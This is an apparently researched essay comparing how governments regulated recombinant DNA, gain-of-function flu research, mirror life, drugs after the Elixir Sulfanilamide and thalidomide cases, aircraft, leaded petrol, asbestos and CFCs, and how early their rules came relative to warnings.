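Several findings contributed to this. Mutant organisms had already proved unusually weak, and the biologist Bernard Davis argued that natural selection would work against recombinant ones too, since a bacterium carrying foreign genes would compete badly outside the laboratory. Scientists also learned that DNA often moves between different organisms in nature, which nobody at Asilomar had known, so the new combinations were less unnatural than they had seemed. As the experiments multiplied, the feared diseases did not appear. Grace concludes that the dangers were probably close to non-existent. She adds that a forecast of a small chance of serious harm is not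 refuted when no harm occurs, and that scientists still disagree about whether their predecessors should have known better in 1975.

The weakened *E. coli* used as a safeguard turned out to be hardier than its designers believed, so it would have protected people less well than they expected if the danger had been real. The physical precautions were useful in any case, because fast progress had drawn in scientists from other fields who had never learned to handle microbes, and their habits shocked more experienced colleagues. ORF Middle East, a policy institute, credits the conference with influencing the biosafety levels that laboratories now use worldwide.

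### Was the danger real, or was compliance cheap?

Many of the scientists and officials who acted early on recombinant DNA clearly took the danger seriously, though that may not fully explain why they acted early. Berg gave up an experiment he wanted to do, and the signatories of the 1974 letter, who included leading molecular biologists, asked their own field to stop work at an exciting time.

But the pause was also unusually easy to comply with. It lasted seven months before Asilomar met. The field was small, and most of its members depended on the same few funders. Nobody had a product on sale or investors waiting for one. The scientists wrote the rules themselves, and many hoped this would keep legislators from writing stricter ones. Grace lists that hope, the wish to get on with experiments, and a common feeling that nobody should constrain science among the motives that would have made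 it hard to shut the research down if it had looked dangerous but not provably so.

The failed bills are the closest thing to a test of the view that the guidelines' light burden mattered most. The bills would have been more restrictive than the guidelines, since they would have applied to companies and taken some control away from scientists. Their failure fits that view, but there was also less reason to be afraid by 1978. I suspect that sincere fear started the process and that the light burden explains why it ended in rules everyone obeyed.

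The *Issues in Science and Technology* essay objects to the usual story for a different reason. It argues that scientists' self-policing was a small part of a longer negotiation with cities, officials and neighbours, although people often cite Asilomar as proof that scientists can govern risky research by themselves. Residents of Ann Arbor, Princeton, Berkeley and several other places also worked out local rules, and none simply adopted the NIH version. The essay adds that Cambridge later became a centre of the biotechnology industry, and credits the ordinance with building the necessary trust. The ordinance evidently did not drive the industry away, but it is harder to say whether it attracted firms, since Harvard and MIT would have done that anyway.

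The organisers of Asilomar deliberately excluded the genetic engineering of human beings and military uses of the technology, although one working group still called for a treaty against biological weapons made with it. Sheldon Krimsky, a historian of the controversy whom Grace quotes, complained that the scientists considered only the experiments they wanted to do themselves, and so ignored commercial uses and misuse. The narrow agenda probably made agreement easier, but it also meant that the early rules covered only laboratory accidents.

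Grace wrote her study to find out whether early work on the risks of AI had any successful precedent. She found that the problems posed by AI and recombinant DNA were both new, hard to reason about and hard to learn about by trial and error. She also found that leading biologists had organised the response to recombinant DNA themselves, and that they were dealing with experiments already possible, whereas the work on AI concerned dangers fifteen or more years off. Another difference, perhaps more important for governments, is that NIH enforced its guidelines as a condition of its grants. Such a condition doesn't bind a company that pays for its own research, as most developers of advanced AI do.

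### Altered bird flu

In 2011 two research teams, one in the Netherlands and one in the United States, reported that they had altered the H5N1 bird-flu virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which scientists use as a stand-in for humans. A US government advisory board first asked the journals to leave out the details, then recommended publishing revised versions, and both papers appeared in 2012. Meanwhile, flu researchers voluntarily paused such work for about a year.

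This time the warning reached the government after the experiments were over. In October 2014 the US government stopped new funding for research that might make the influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous. It lifted the pause in December 2017 and reviewed proposals case by case instead. Officials issued policies in 2012, 2014, 2017 and 2024. In May 2025 President Trump ordered a new suspension and a new policy, which appeared in July 2026 as the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026).

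The new policy forbids federal funding for research that could seriously harm society by, for example, making a microbe spread more easily or resist treatment. If a project only might have such a result, an independent board must review it first. Institutions that break the rules can lose their current federal funding and up to five years of future life-science grants. The agencies had until mid-November 2026 to issue detailed guidance, and universities have until mid-January 2027 to set up their own review committees.

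Microbiologists have objected that the policy covers too much. The American Society for Microbiology's chief strategy officer told CIDRAP (*Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*) that the country should invest in safer facilities and training instead of banning research that helps treat illness. According to the Chinese news report *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (Huxiu, 2026), 40 projects suspended in 2025 remain on hold, about half of them on tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long wanted stricter control of such research, thinks the policy could prove too loose or too strict in practice.

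These disputes support the view that scientists reached agreement easily at Asilomar because they had to give up little. In 1974 biologists gave up a few experiments for a few months. Flu researchers stood to lose whole lines of work that some of them considered essential for preparing for a pandemic, and the argument has gone on for fifteen years.

The government still enforces its rules through federal funding, as it did in 1976. According to a footnote in the 2026 policy, stopping all such research would take further legislation. The policy only "strongly encouraged" institutions without federal funding to adopt equivalent oversight, so a company that takes no federal money can stay outside the system. Institutions that do take federal money must also look for dangerous work among their privately funded projects and report it every year, which goes somewhat further than the old guidelines.

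### Mirror life

Many biological molecules could exist in two forms that mirror each other, like a left and a right hand. Life uses only one form of each. Its nucleic acids are right-handed and its proteins are left-handed, as Chemistry World explains. "Mirror life", which nobody has made, would be an organism built from the opposite forms.

In December 2024 a group of scientists, including Nobel laureates, warned in *Science* about the dangers of mirror bacteria. Immune systems recognise microbes partly by the shape of their molecules, so mirror bacteria might infect people, animals and plants with little resistance, and natural predators might be unable to consume them. An accompanying report concluded that mirror bacteria "should not be developed". The group thought a viable mirror microbe was probably at least ten years away. In *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life*, Kalra, Nicotra and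 colleagues (2026) think scientists might be able to create it in ten to thirty years.

The idea predates 2024. The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror* traces it to 1992, when scientists writing in *Science* observed that such organisms would have built-in immunity to attack from normal life. If that remark counts as technical awareness, governments took more than thirty years to act, but it would be harsh to judge them by that measure because there was almost nothing to restrict in 1992.

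Officials began to look into the 2024 warning within weeks. The British government's chief scientific adviser held a meeting of experts on 22 January 2025. The Government Office for Science (2025) published the notes that June, though they are not government policy. They distinguish mirror components, such as single proteins, from anything able to reproduce itself. The components might make useful medicines and materials, and a ban on everything called "mirror life" could end that work.

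Most of what followed was also advice. The World Health Organization published its *Q&A on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026) in February. The UN's Scientific Advisory Board, in a brief described by the United Nations University (UNU), called for responsible policy well before mirror life becomes feasible. In June UKRI, Britain's public research funder, listed work towards mirror organisms among its examples of research open to misuse. Its *Policy statement on biological and biomedical research with potential misuse risk* requires applicants to identify the risks and show how they will manage them, but does not rule such work out. In July the UK Government's *UK Biological Security Strategy* (2026) implementation report warned that major advances in mirror biology could have dangerous consequences in the longer term, and committed officials to working with experts and industry to understand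 such advances and reduce the risks.

The United States went furthest. Its July 2026 policy, issued nineteen months after the warning in *Science*, forbids federal funding for creating mirror organisms, though it mentions them only in footnotes. Since the danger would begin with the first living organism rather than the first sale, it makes sense to measure the margin from the rule to the first creation. If that is ten to thirty years away, the margin is +10 to +30 years for federally funded scientists. For everyone else there is no margin yet because, according to Huxiu's report, no government has passed a law against the research.

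Scientists have again agreed most easily where they have least to lose. Ireland (2026), in *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'*, quotes a synthetic biologist who says almost everyone opposes creating mirror life, but finds that preventing it is harder than it sounds. Few scientists would lose much by promising never to build a mirror bacterium, but many more could lose by giving up the mirror molecules and cell parts that might lead to one. When organisers polled a workshop in October 2025, 80% of respondents thought governments should already be considering regulation, according to the University of Kent's *A New Social Compact to Grapple with 'Mirror Life'*. Only 27% wanted to prohibit research aimed at creating mirror organisms at this stage, while 31% opposed a ban and 42% were unsure.

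Graded containment worked well enough for recombinant DNA, but it may be the wrong model for mirror life. Grace gives the example of a dangerous organism that escapes from a laboratory about once a month, and better precautions that halve the chance of an outbreak. If the organism causes a brief stomach ache, the precautions halve the harm, but if it destroys civilisation, they only delay that by about a month.

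Kalra, Crawford and colleagues (2026), in *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, argue for prevention on similar grounds. They expect few reliable warning signs before the first success, after which containment might already be impossible, so governments could not start with loose rules and tighten them later. They consider an agreement among allies too narrow, since a mirror organism made in any country could spread worldwide. They want the United States to promise never to build one, even if it suspects that others are trying, and to seek collective restraint, starting with China. Because treaties and laws take years to negotiate, they recommend starting on them now.

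## How did some products come to need approval before sale?

The rules for fission and recombinant DNA each followed a particular warning, but an approval regime does not need one. It makes companies prove that each new product is safe before selling it, so officials can stop a danger that nobody foresaw when legislators passed the law. The best-documented example is American drug law, which Congress built in 1906, 1938 and 1962, acting the second and third times only after a disaster.

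### Officials could check the label but not the medicine

The Pure Food and Drugs Act of 1906 let federal officials seize impure or falsely labelled medicines, but only once they were on sale. The American Medical Association, the main doctors' organisation, had wanted the government to evaluate medicines too, according to Junod's *FDA and Clinical Drug Trials*, a history from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the US drug regulator. Congress left that out, but it did make companies name eleven dangerous ingredients, such as opium, on the label, and many manufacturers stopped using those ingredients.

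In 1911 the Supreme Court weakened the Act further, in a case about a product called Dr. Johnson's Cure for Cancer. It ruled that the Act covered false statements about what was in the bottle, but not about what the medicine could cure. Congress then banned false claims of a cure, but only if the seller intended to defraud.

In the 1930s, officials seized Banbar, a mixture of milk sugar and a plant called horsetail that diabetics were taking instead of insulin. The maker showed the court thank-you letters from his customers. The officials matched some of the letters with death certificates showing that the writers had died of diabetes. The court decided that the maker had not meant to deceive anyone, so Banbar stayed on sale until 1938.

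### The Elixir Sulfanilamide deaths

By the 1930s the 1906 Act was widely recognised as obsolete, but a replacement had stalled in Congress. *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death* (Ballentine, 1981) describes how a liquid form of the drug sulfanilamide revived it. Sulfanilamide treated streptococcal infections effectively, and patients had taken it safely as tablets and powder. In June 1937 a salesman for the S.E. Massengill Company of Tennessee reported that customers wanted a liquid. The company's chief chemist found that the drug dissolved in diethylene glycol, a chemical normally used as antifreeze. The company tested the mixture for flavour, appearance and fragrance, but not for toxicity, because no law required it to.

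Massengill sent out 633 shipments, starting in early September. The elixir killed 71 adults and 34 children, according to The Scientist's *The Elixir Tragedy, 1937*. Many of the children had only had sore throats. Before the elixir shipped, several medical journals had reported that diethylene glycol was toxic and could damage the kidneys. A few simple animal tests would also have revealed the danger.

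The FDA heard about the deaths on 14 October and put nearly all of its 239 inspectors and chemists to work finding the bottles. It could legally seize them only on a technicality. The label was false because "elixir" implied that the liquid contained alcohol, and it contained none. If Massengill had called the product a "solution", the FDA could not have acted. The searchers recovered all but about six of the 240 gallons, and those six had caused all the deaths.

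Congress passed the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act in June 1938, about nine months after the elixir's first shipments, so the margin was about −9 months. Congress could act this fast partly because a bill was already pending. After the deaths, Congress added a section on new drugs to that bill, which Junod says attracted relatively little discussion.

### A company could sell if it heard nothing for sixty days

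Under the 1938 Act (reproduced in Farm-to-Consumer Legal Defense Fund, 2018), no company could ship a new drug across state lines until it had an application in effect. The application had to include full reports of the company's safety tests, the drug's composition, the manufacturing methods and the proposed label. Officials could refuse it if the tests were inadequate or the results did not show that the drug was safe. They could also refuse it if they had too little information to decide, so they did not have to prove that a drug was dangerous to keep it off the market.

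But if officials did nothing, the application took effect on the sixtieth day. They could postpone that date, but to no later than 180 days after filing. Junod explains that the law presumed most drugs would go on sale, and so made approval the default. The Act also did not require a company to show that its drug worked, although the FDA kept some worthless treatments for cancer and diabetes off the market by classing them as unsafe.

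### Frances Kelsey and thalidomide

Frances Kelsey, a doctor and pharmacologist, joined the FDA in August 1960. A month later she received her second assignment, an application from the Merrell company to sell thalidomide, a sleeping pill already popular in Europe. In an interview published by the FDA, she recalled that her supervisors had picked it for a beginner because they expected no problems with a sleeping pill.

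Kelsey reviewed the evidence from patients, a chemist and another pharmacologist reviewed the rest, and all three found faults. Merrell had sent in about thirty doctors' reports, many of which read more like testimonials than scientific studies. Kelsey told the company that the application was incomplete, which kept the drug off the market until Merrell supplied more. She had sixty days to do this each time. On the fifty-ninth day, someone at the FDA checked that a letter had gone out, because staff feared approving a drug by forgetting about it, which Kelsey understood had happened once.

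Early in 1961 Kelsey read a letter in the *British Medical Journal* from a doctor whose patients had developed painful tingling in their hands and feet after taking thalidomide for some time. A simple sleeping pill should not have damaged nerves, so she asked Merrell for more proof of safety. She also began to worry about pregnancy. Doctors had recently learned that several drugs could harm a fetus or a newborn, and a woman might take thalidomide throughout her pregnancy. Merrell had no good evidence on this risk and was unwilling to do a study, though it offered to put a warning on the label.

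Merrell pressed Kelsey hard. It had hoped to be selling thalidomide by Christmas 1960, the best season for sedatives, but it missed that Christmas and the next. On 30 November 1961 Merrell told the FDA that the German manufacturer was withdrawing the drug because it might cause birth defects. Kelsey had suspected some harm to the child, but she was surprised that it took the form of missing arms and legs.

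*50 Years Ago* (Clarke, 2012) reports that thousands of children in Europe were born with shortened, missing or flipper-like limbs. The website A Mighty Girl puts the number outside the United States at more than 10,000. Kelsey recalled that about seventeen affected children were born in the United States, and that roughly half of their mothers had obtained the drug abroad.

The 1938 Act had been in force for 22 years when Merrell first hoped to sell the drug, so the margin was about +22 years. If technical awareness of the birth defects dates from November 1961, the response lag was about −23 years, meaning the rule came before that awareness. Congress had required review before sale because of a poisonous solvent, and Kelsey, a reviewer, used that requirement to stop thalidomide, a sedative with a completely different danger. She needed neither a new law nor proof that thalidomide had hurt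 anyone. Kelsey said her objections were largely theoretical, because there was no evidence that the drug was safe.

This partly answers Collingridge, who thought officials could rarely justify early control because they knew too little about the harm. Under the 1938 Act, that ignorance was itself a reason to refuse approval. But requiring approval before sale did not guarantee that thalidomide would be refused. According to Clarke, Canada and 20 European and African countries had already approved it. Kelsey's supervisors had expected an easy case, and a less demanding reviewer might have approved the drug.

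The approval requirement also had a large gap, since it covered sales but not experiments. While Kelsey was reviewing the application, Merrell gave samples of thalidomide to more than 1,000 American doctors. It told some of them that the drug was about to go on sale and that they need not worry much about records. The FDA knew of only thirty or forty of these doctors. It obtained the full list in April 1962, nearly five months after the news from Germany, and then sent inspectors to every doctor on it. By Kelsey's account, the samples caused roughly eight to ten of the American cases.

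The samples may also have delayed the discovery of the danger. A German researcher, H. Weicker, asked American medical centres whether they had seen more of these deformities. Only one had, in Cincinnati, where Merrell was based. Weicker believed that thalidomide was on general sale in the United States, so he took the lack of cases elsewhere as evidence that the drug was not to blame.

### What the 1962 amendments added

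Senator Estes Kefauver had been holding hearings on the drug industry since the late 1950s, at first about high prices and soon about the quality of the companies' research. One former medical director told him that every industry had failures, but drug companies "market so many of their failures". Kefauver's bill made no progress until *The Washington Post* published the story of Kelsey and thalidomide in 1962. Congress then passed the bill unanimously, and it became law that October.

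The table compares the main parts of the system under each law. The 1962 column includes the regulations the FDA issued to carry out the amendments.

| | 1906 Act | 1938 Act | 1962 amendments |
|---|---|---|---|
| What a company must show before sale | Nothing | The drug is safe | The drug is safe and works |
| If the regulator stays silent | There is no review | The company can sell after 60 days | The drug stays off the market |
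| Trials on people | No rules | Officials could set rules, but did not until 1961 | Animal tests first, then trials under rules on consent and record-keeping |
| After sale | Officials can seize impure or mislabelled drugs | Officials can also suspend a drug that proves unsafe | Companies must also report new evidence, and officials can suspend a drug at once in an emergency |

The best-known change, requiring proof that a drug works, had little to do with thalidomide, which was an effective sedative. The new controls on trials more directly addressed what had gone wrong. Before giving a drug to anyone, a company now had to send the FDA the results of its animal tests, its trial plan and the names of the doctors taking part. Doctors had to obtain patients' consent, although the U.S. Congress's *Drug Amendments of 1962* let them skip this where they judged it not feasible or against the patient's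 interests.

The regulations of 1963 also divided testing into phases. A company typically starts with a few people to find a tolerable dose, moves to a small number of patients with the disease, and then runs large trials that compare the drug with another treatment or a dummy pill. This way, only a few people take the drug when the least is known about it, and officials can stop the work between phases if the results look bad. After approval, many more people take the drug, often for longer and alongside other medicines. Rare harms may appear only then, so the law also makes companies keep records and report what they learn.

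Congress required "substantial evidence", which lawyers consider a weaker standard of proof than others it could have chosen. But the evidence had to come from "adequate and well-controlled investigations", and this turned out to be the stricter requirement. Under the FDA's 1970 definition of that phrase, uncontrolled studies no longer counted, and a company defending an older drug needed positive results from at least two clinical studies.

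Congress could ask for such trials because researchers had recently worked out how to run them. In a trial published in 1948, the British statistician Austin Bradford Hill and his colleagues tested streptomycin, a new antibiotic, against tuberculosis. There was too little of the drug to treat everyone, so they assigned patients to it at random and compared them with the rest. Even in 1951, one expert estimated that 45% of clinical trials had no comparison group. If Congress had demanded proof of effectiveness in 1906, officials would have lacked a good way to test for it and would have had to rely on opinions and testimonials, much as the court did with Banbar.

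The amendments also required the FDA to check whether every drug it had let through since 1938 worked. Thirty panels of outside experts began reviewing the evidence in 1966. Manufacturers of drugs that the panels judged ineffective went to court and won some early delays. The FDA could remove these drugs at a reasonable pace only after its 1970 rules let it refuse a hearing to any company without proper trials. The drugs already had customers and firms to defend them, which is the kind of entrenchment Collingridge described.

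### Did the gate keep out too much?

Economists and doctors soon began to argue that the 1962 amendments had harmed patients more than they helped them. Peltzman (1973), in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, counted drugs whose chemical formula nobody had sold before. Companies introduced an average of 41.5 a year from 1951 to 1962, and 16.1 a year from 1963 to 1970.

The number might have fallen anyway, for example because companies had run out of easy discoveries. To check this, Peltzman built a model that predicted new drugs from the number of prescriptions sold, spending on doctors and the stock of drugs already developed. He fitted it to data from 1948 to 1962, then used it to estimate how many drugs would have appeared in later years without the amendments. The estimate was about 41 a year, roughly 25 more than actually appeared, and he attributed the whole difference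 to the law. Fifteen years of data is not much evidence for such a strong conclusion, but a comparison with Britain gives it some support. The United States introduced 1.13 times as many new drugs as Britain in 1960–61, but only 0.52 times as many in 1966–71.

Peltzman estimated that most of the new drugs lost after the amendments would have been useful. On his figures, the benefits patients lost from good drugs far exceeded what they saved on bad ones, and the net cost was like a tax of 5–10% on all drug purchases. The paper does not cover the amendments' effects on safety, so the figure leaves out the value of preventing another disaster like thalidomide.

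Other critics focused on drugs that reached Americans late. Louis Lasagna, a clinical pharmacologist, had testified at Kefauver's hearings that it was "shocking" that patients received experimental drugs without any FDA regulation. He and William Wardell later wrote *Regulation and Drug Development*, which has a chapter on what the delay in new drugs, or "drug lag," meant for treatment. Wardell's best-known example was nitrazepam, a sleeping pill that went on sale in Britain five years before the FDA cleared it in 1971. Econlib, an economics website, cites his estimate that more than 3,700 Americans may have died in the meantime from less safe sedatives.

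Merrell had made the same case for thalidomide. In April 1961 it argued that the drug was safer than barbiturates, the usual sleeping pills, because people could not kill themselves with it. Kelsey thought there was some truth in this, but not enough to outweigh what nobody yet knew about the drug. If Wardell was right, the argument was sound for nitrazepam, but accepting it for thalidomide would have been disastrous. A reviewer with both applications could not have told them apart by the argument alone.

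Defenders of the system could reply that much of the delay came from how people ran it. The General Accounting Office, which audited the government for Congress, found several causes of the drug lag, most of which called for better working practices at the FDA and in the companies. The Cato Institute's *Rx*, which reports this finding, instead blames a deeper fault in the regulation itself. The auditors' explanation fits delays like nitrazepam's better than it fits Peltzman's missing drugs, since faster reviews would not bring back drugs that companies never developed because the trials cost too much.

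Policy experts at first gave the cost studies an "exceedingly chilly" reception, according to another essay from the Cato Institute. That changed at least in part, and by 1976 the FDA had begun to concede that a drug lag existed, according to Reason's *Spotlight* (1976), a magazine profile sympathetic to Peltzman. The Congressional Research Service's *How FDA Approves Drugs and Regulates Their Safety and Effectiveness* (2013) describes further laws that Congress passed in later decades to speed up approvals. Congress kept the requirement to prove safety and effectiveness before sale.

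The argument came back with COVID-19, when Mulligan's *Peltzman Revisited* (2021) applied a similar analysis to the vaccines, which the FDA had reviewed unusually fast. According to the Becker Friedman Institute, an economics centre at the University of Chicago, Mulligan put the cost of a half-year delay at about a trillion dollars in the United States alone. The estimate shows how expensive an approval requirement can be in an emergency, but it is for vaccines that worked, and nobody could be sure they did until the trials had finished.

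### Aircraft certification and the Boeing 737 MAX

Aircraft makers also need official approval, and this requirement too came after the product. The Wright brothers first flew in December 1903 and sold an aeroplane to the US Army in 1909. Congress did not provide for federal certification of civil aircraft until the Air Commerce Act of 1926, more than 22 years after the first flight. Counting from the sale to the Army, the margin was about −17 years.

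Today a manufacturer applies to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) for a type certificate, which covers a design. The two sides settle which safety rules apply, and the manufacturer uses calculations, ground tests and flight tests to show that the design meets them. Each aircraft then needs its own certificate of airworthiness. A company that modifies an approved design can ask the FAA to amend the old certificate, and the review then concentrates on the changes. The FAA authorises some of the manufacturer's own employees to decide on the agency's behalf whether parts of the design comply.

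The FAA certified the first Boeing 737 in 1967. In March 2017 it amended that certificate to cover the 737 MAX, the twelfth variation on the original. The MAX had new flight-control software, MCAS, which could push the aircraft's nose down without a command from the pilots. MCAS relied on one of the two sensors that measured the angle of the wings to the oncoming air, so a single faulty sensor could set it off.

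That happened on a Lion Air flight in Indonesia on 28 October 2018. A third pilot travelling in the cockpit told the crew to cut power to the controls that MCAS was moving. The captain did not mention this in the maintenance log. The next day a different crew took off in the same aircraft, and MCAS pushed the nose down more than twenty times before the plane crashed, killing all 189 people on board. The FAA issued an emergency directive to pilots but let the MAX keep flying. On 10 March 2019 the same fault brought down an Ethiopian Airlines flight, killing 157 more.

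The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), written by the committee's Democratic staff, blamed both Boeing and its regulator, the FAA. It found that Boeing's engineers had made faulty assumptions about how quickly pilots would respond, and that its managers had not been open about the aircraft. It called the FAA's oversight "grossly insufficient" and attributed this to regulatory capture, meaning that the agency had come to serve the company it was supposed to check. Boeing and the FAA suggested that the certification had followed the rules. The committee replied that the rules needed repair if an aircraft could comply with them and still crash twice in five months.

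The margin for the 737 MAX was about +91 years, because the law dated from 1926 and the aircraft entered service in 2017. A positive margin therefore shows only that a rule came first, not that anyone applied it well.

The FDA relies on companies' own tests too, and Kelsey never ran a trial of thalidomide. But she worked for the government, and Merrell could not sell the drug until she and her colleagues were satisfied. In the early 1960s, FDA staff also began checking the results that companies submitted against doctors' records, and found serious discrepancies. The Justice Department prosecuted one doctor for falsifying records. In 1967 the FDA set up a separate unit for these inspections, which Kelsey later led.

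## Why did other warnings wait decades, and what explains the difference?

Frances Kelsey could keep thalidomide off the American market because the law required its maker to answer her doubts. No such law covered leaded petrol, asbestos or the chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) used in spray cans. Rules for all three came decades after the first sales, though not always for the same reason.

### Leaded petrol

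In the early 1920s General Motors had a new high-performance engine that suffered badly from knock, which happens when petrol ignites too early. Thomas Midgley, the company's chief chemist, found that adding tetraethyl lead to the petrol stopped it. People already knew that lead was poisonous. Needleman and Gee write in *Lead in petrol 'makes the mind give way'* that one of America's earliest public health laws, from 1723, banned lead coils in rum stills.

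In 1922 the chemist William Mansfield Clark warned the US Public Health Service that lead dust would hang low over busy streets and seriously threaten public health. The Surgeon General, who ran the Service, asked General Motors whether it had considered this. Midgley replied that the company had thought about it very seriously, "although no actual experimental data has been taken", and that the average street would probably have no detectable lead. Sales began early in 1923.

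Officials knew about the danger before anyone could buy leaded gasoline, but the Public Health Service could only investigate and advise. General Motors paid the Bureau of Mines, a federal agency, to run animal tests. In 1924, General Motors, DuPont and Standard Oil set up the additive's maker, the Ethyl Corporation. The Bureau agreed to send Ethyl its draft reports for approval and to write "ethyl" instead of "lead", even in internal letters. Yandell Henderson, a Yale physiologist, refused to join the study because he wanted an unbiased one, with proof of safety before general sale. He soon lost his long-standing contract with the Bureau.

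In October 1924 five workers at a Standard Oil plant in New Jersey died within days of one another, the first after hallucinating and becoming paranoid. Another 35 had severe symptoms, and at least six more workers had died at DuPont and General Motors sites. New York State banned the sale of leaded petrol. The day after the fifth death, the Bureau published its finding that the animal tests showed no risk to the public. Critics, including the Surgeon General, replied that the Bureau had tested too few animals for too short a time.

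The Surgeon General called a conference for May 1925, meaning to spend two or three days on alternatives to lead, but it ended in under seven hours. The companies blamed the deaths on careless workers and said nobody had shown any harm to the public. Henderson and other doctors answered that the companies should have to show that the fuel was safe. Emery Hayhurst, an Ohio health official and paid consultant to Ethyl, argued that 27 months of sales would have revealed any poisonings. A week earlier he had privately told the Public Health Service that he agreed with its worried scientists, but that progress could not go on under such restrictions "if we are to survive among the nations".

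Ethyl suspended sales while a committee of scientists investigated. The committee spent seven months studying 252 drivers, garage staff and factory workers, and found no good grounds for a ban. It warned that longer exposure and wider use might change the answer, and asked for publicly funded research to continue. The Public Health Service never did that research. In 1926 it recommended a limit on the additive, which Ethyl accepted voluntarily, and sales resumed. For the next 40 years Ethyl and General Motors conducted and paid for every study of the product.

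Robert Kehoe, who ran a laboratory that the companies funded, found lead in factory workers who did not handle the additive, and later in Mexican farmers. He concluded that lead in the body was natural and not very harmful. *Clair Patterson and Robert Kehoe* (Needleman, 1998) presents Kehoe as the industry's designated spokesman and Patterson, a geochemist, as his opposite. In the 1960s and 1970s, Patterson and other independent scientists showed that people were carrying hundreds of times more lead than before the industrial revolution.

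The first binding federal limits came in the 1970s, partly because new cars needed catalytic converters to clean their exhaust, and lead ruins the platinum in them. The Oxford Lead Symposium recounts that the Environmental Protection Agency also restricted lead on health grounds, because it feared that someone would invent a converter without platinum. Companies fought the rules up to the Supreme Court and lost. The phase-out ended in 1996, so the response lag was 74 years and the margin −73 years. If we count only to the first limits, the lag was about 50 years and the margin about −50.

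### Asbestos

In 1898 Lucy Deane, a British factory inspector, reported that asbestos dust was injuring workers and that its particles looked sharp and jagged under a microscope. Manufacturers had been using asbestos since about the 1850s. The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2001) treats her report as the first credible warning. Deane worked for the government, so the state knew as soon as she did, and the whole delay was a failure to act.

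Britain made its first rules on asbestos dust in 1931, but they covered only certain factory work and left out the builders and insulation workers who cut and fitted the material elsewhere. In 1998 the British government decided to ban white asbestos, the most widely used kind. The European Union followed in 1999 and gave its members until 2005 to comply. The response lag from her report was 33 years to the partial rules and more than a century to the bans. The margins were about −75 and −145 years.

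These figures overstate the delay a little, because Deane described injury from dust and most of the later alarm was about cancer. The European Environment Agency counts mesothelioma, a cancer that asbestos causes decades after exposure, as an unknown danger until 1959. The bans still came 40 years after that. By the late 1990s asbestos was killing about 3,000 people a year in Britain, and researchers expected 250,000 to 400,000 more asbestos cancers in western Europe over the following 35 years.

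### CFCs

Midgley also invented CFCs, which companies sold as refrigerants from the 1930s and later as propellants for spray cans. In 1974 two chemists, Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, warned that the gases could drift into the upper atmosphere and destroy ozone, which shields living things from ultraviolet light. The United States banned most CFC sprays in 1978 (the European Environment Agency dates the ban to 1977), several years before most of Europe. In 1987 governments signed the Montreal Protocol, a treaty to cut CFC production, and it took effect in 1989.

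The American ban on CFCs came about four years after the warning, and the treaty came 13 years after it. Both came long after CFCs went on sale, with margins of −40 to −50 years for the ban and −50 to −60 for the treaty. Governments could hardly have done better on what anyone knew, because CFCs had been on sale for some forty years before the warning. CFCs therefore fit Collingridge's dilemma well, while leaded petrol does not, because the warning about it came before it went on sale.

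The American ban also came before Joe Farman and his colleagues reported the ozone hole over Antarctica in 1985. Officials restricted CFC sprays based on a theory, and their decision is the best evidence that governments can act on a danger before anyone has seen the damage.

### What the "Late lessons" reports found

The European Environment Agency, an EU body that supplies information to policymakers, published 14 case studies in 2001, including ones on asbestos and CFCs. It asked each author to date the first credible warning, describe what authorities did about it, set out the costs and benefits, and draw lessons. The agency's second volume, *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013), added leaded petrol, mercury, tobacco smoke and others.

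The editors of the 2001 volume chose well-known hazards whose effects scientists by then understood well enough to judge the response. Many chapter authors had taken part in the events they described, which the editors disclosed. Farman wrote the chapter on CFCs, and a doctor who had helped set up Britain's first register of mesothelioma cases co-wrote the one on asbestos. Their involvement gave the chapters expertise, but perhaps also some sympathy for the people who had given the warnings.

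The 2001 volume's preface suggests that a lack of political will did more to delay action than a lack of trusted information. Prevention usually costs identifiable firms money immediately, while the harm comes later and falls on people who may never learn its cause. In most of the cases, someone had also claimed, with unwarranted certainty, that there was no danger.

The editors concluded that how much proof a government demands should depend on the harm that could come from acting needlessly and from failing to act. Their model is John Snow, a London doctor who in 1854 persuaded officials to remove the handle of a water pump that he blamed for cholera. Most experts rejected his theory, but if he had been wrong, his neighbours would only have had to fetch water from somewhere else, whereas few decisions about a new technology are so easy to reverse.

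### How many warnings were false alarms?

A government that acted on every warning would also restrict harmless products. The editors of the 2001 volume asked industry representatives for examples of such restrictions but found none suitable. Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner (2007) then searched more widely in *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health*. Hansen and Tickner give a longer account in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, a chapter of the 2013 volume.

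They collected 88 cases that somebody had called an overreaction. A case counted as a false alarm only if regulators had imposed some measure and later evidence gave "high confidence", meaning at least 67%, that the feared risk did not exist. Their verdicts add up as follows.

| Verdict | Cases |
|---|---|
| Evidence still unsettled | 32 |
| Real risk | 28 |
| Alarm, but no regulation | 11 |
| Critics had considered only some of the risks | 7 |
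| Reducing one risk might increase another | 6 |
| False alarm | 4 |

The four were a warning label on the sweetener saccharin, American limits on irradiating food, extra planting against a maize disease in 1971, and the swine flu vaccinations of 1976. The vaccinations did the most harm. In January 1976 a new flu strain infected soldiers at a New Jersey base, and one died. The strain resembled the 1918 virus, which had killed tens of millions, and within two months President Ford decided to vaccinate the whole country. One member of the government's vaccine committee suggested making the vaccine but storing it until the disease spread, but the committee never properly discussed the idea. The flu never came back, but about 40 million people had received the vaccine by the time officials stopped the programme over a rare nerve disease. By mid-December, 107 cases of the disease and six deaths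 had been reported.

Hansen and Tickner conclude that fear of false alarms is misplaced, but their count of four false alarms is probably too low. Cox (2007) objects in *Regulatory False Positives* that the researchers called some risks real without evidence of actual or potential harm. In his view, they treated regulators' deliberately cautious assumptions as facts and doubtful statistical associations as proven causes.

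The large number of unsettled cases is another reason for doubt. Evidence of a real danger tends to emerge eventually, but scientists can rarely prove that something is harmless. The World Health Organization's cancer agency had listed only one substance as probably not causing cancer in people. If a quarter of the 32 unsettled cases were false alarms, there would be 12 false alarms in total instead of four.

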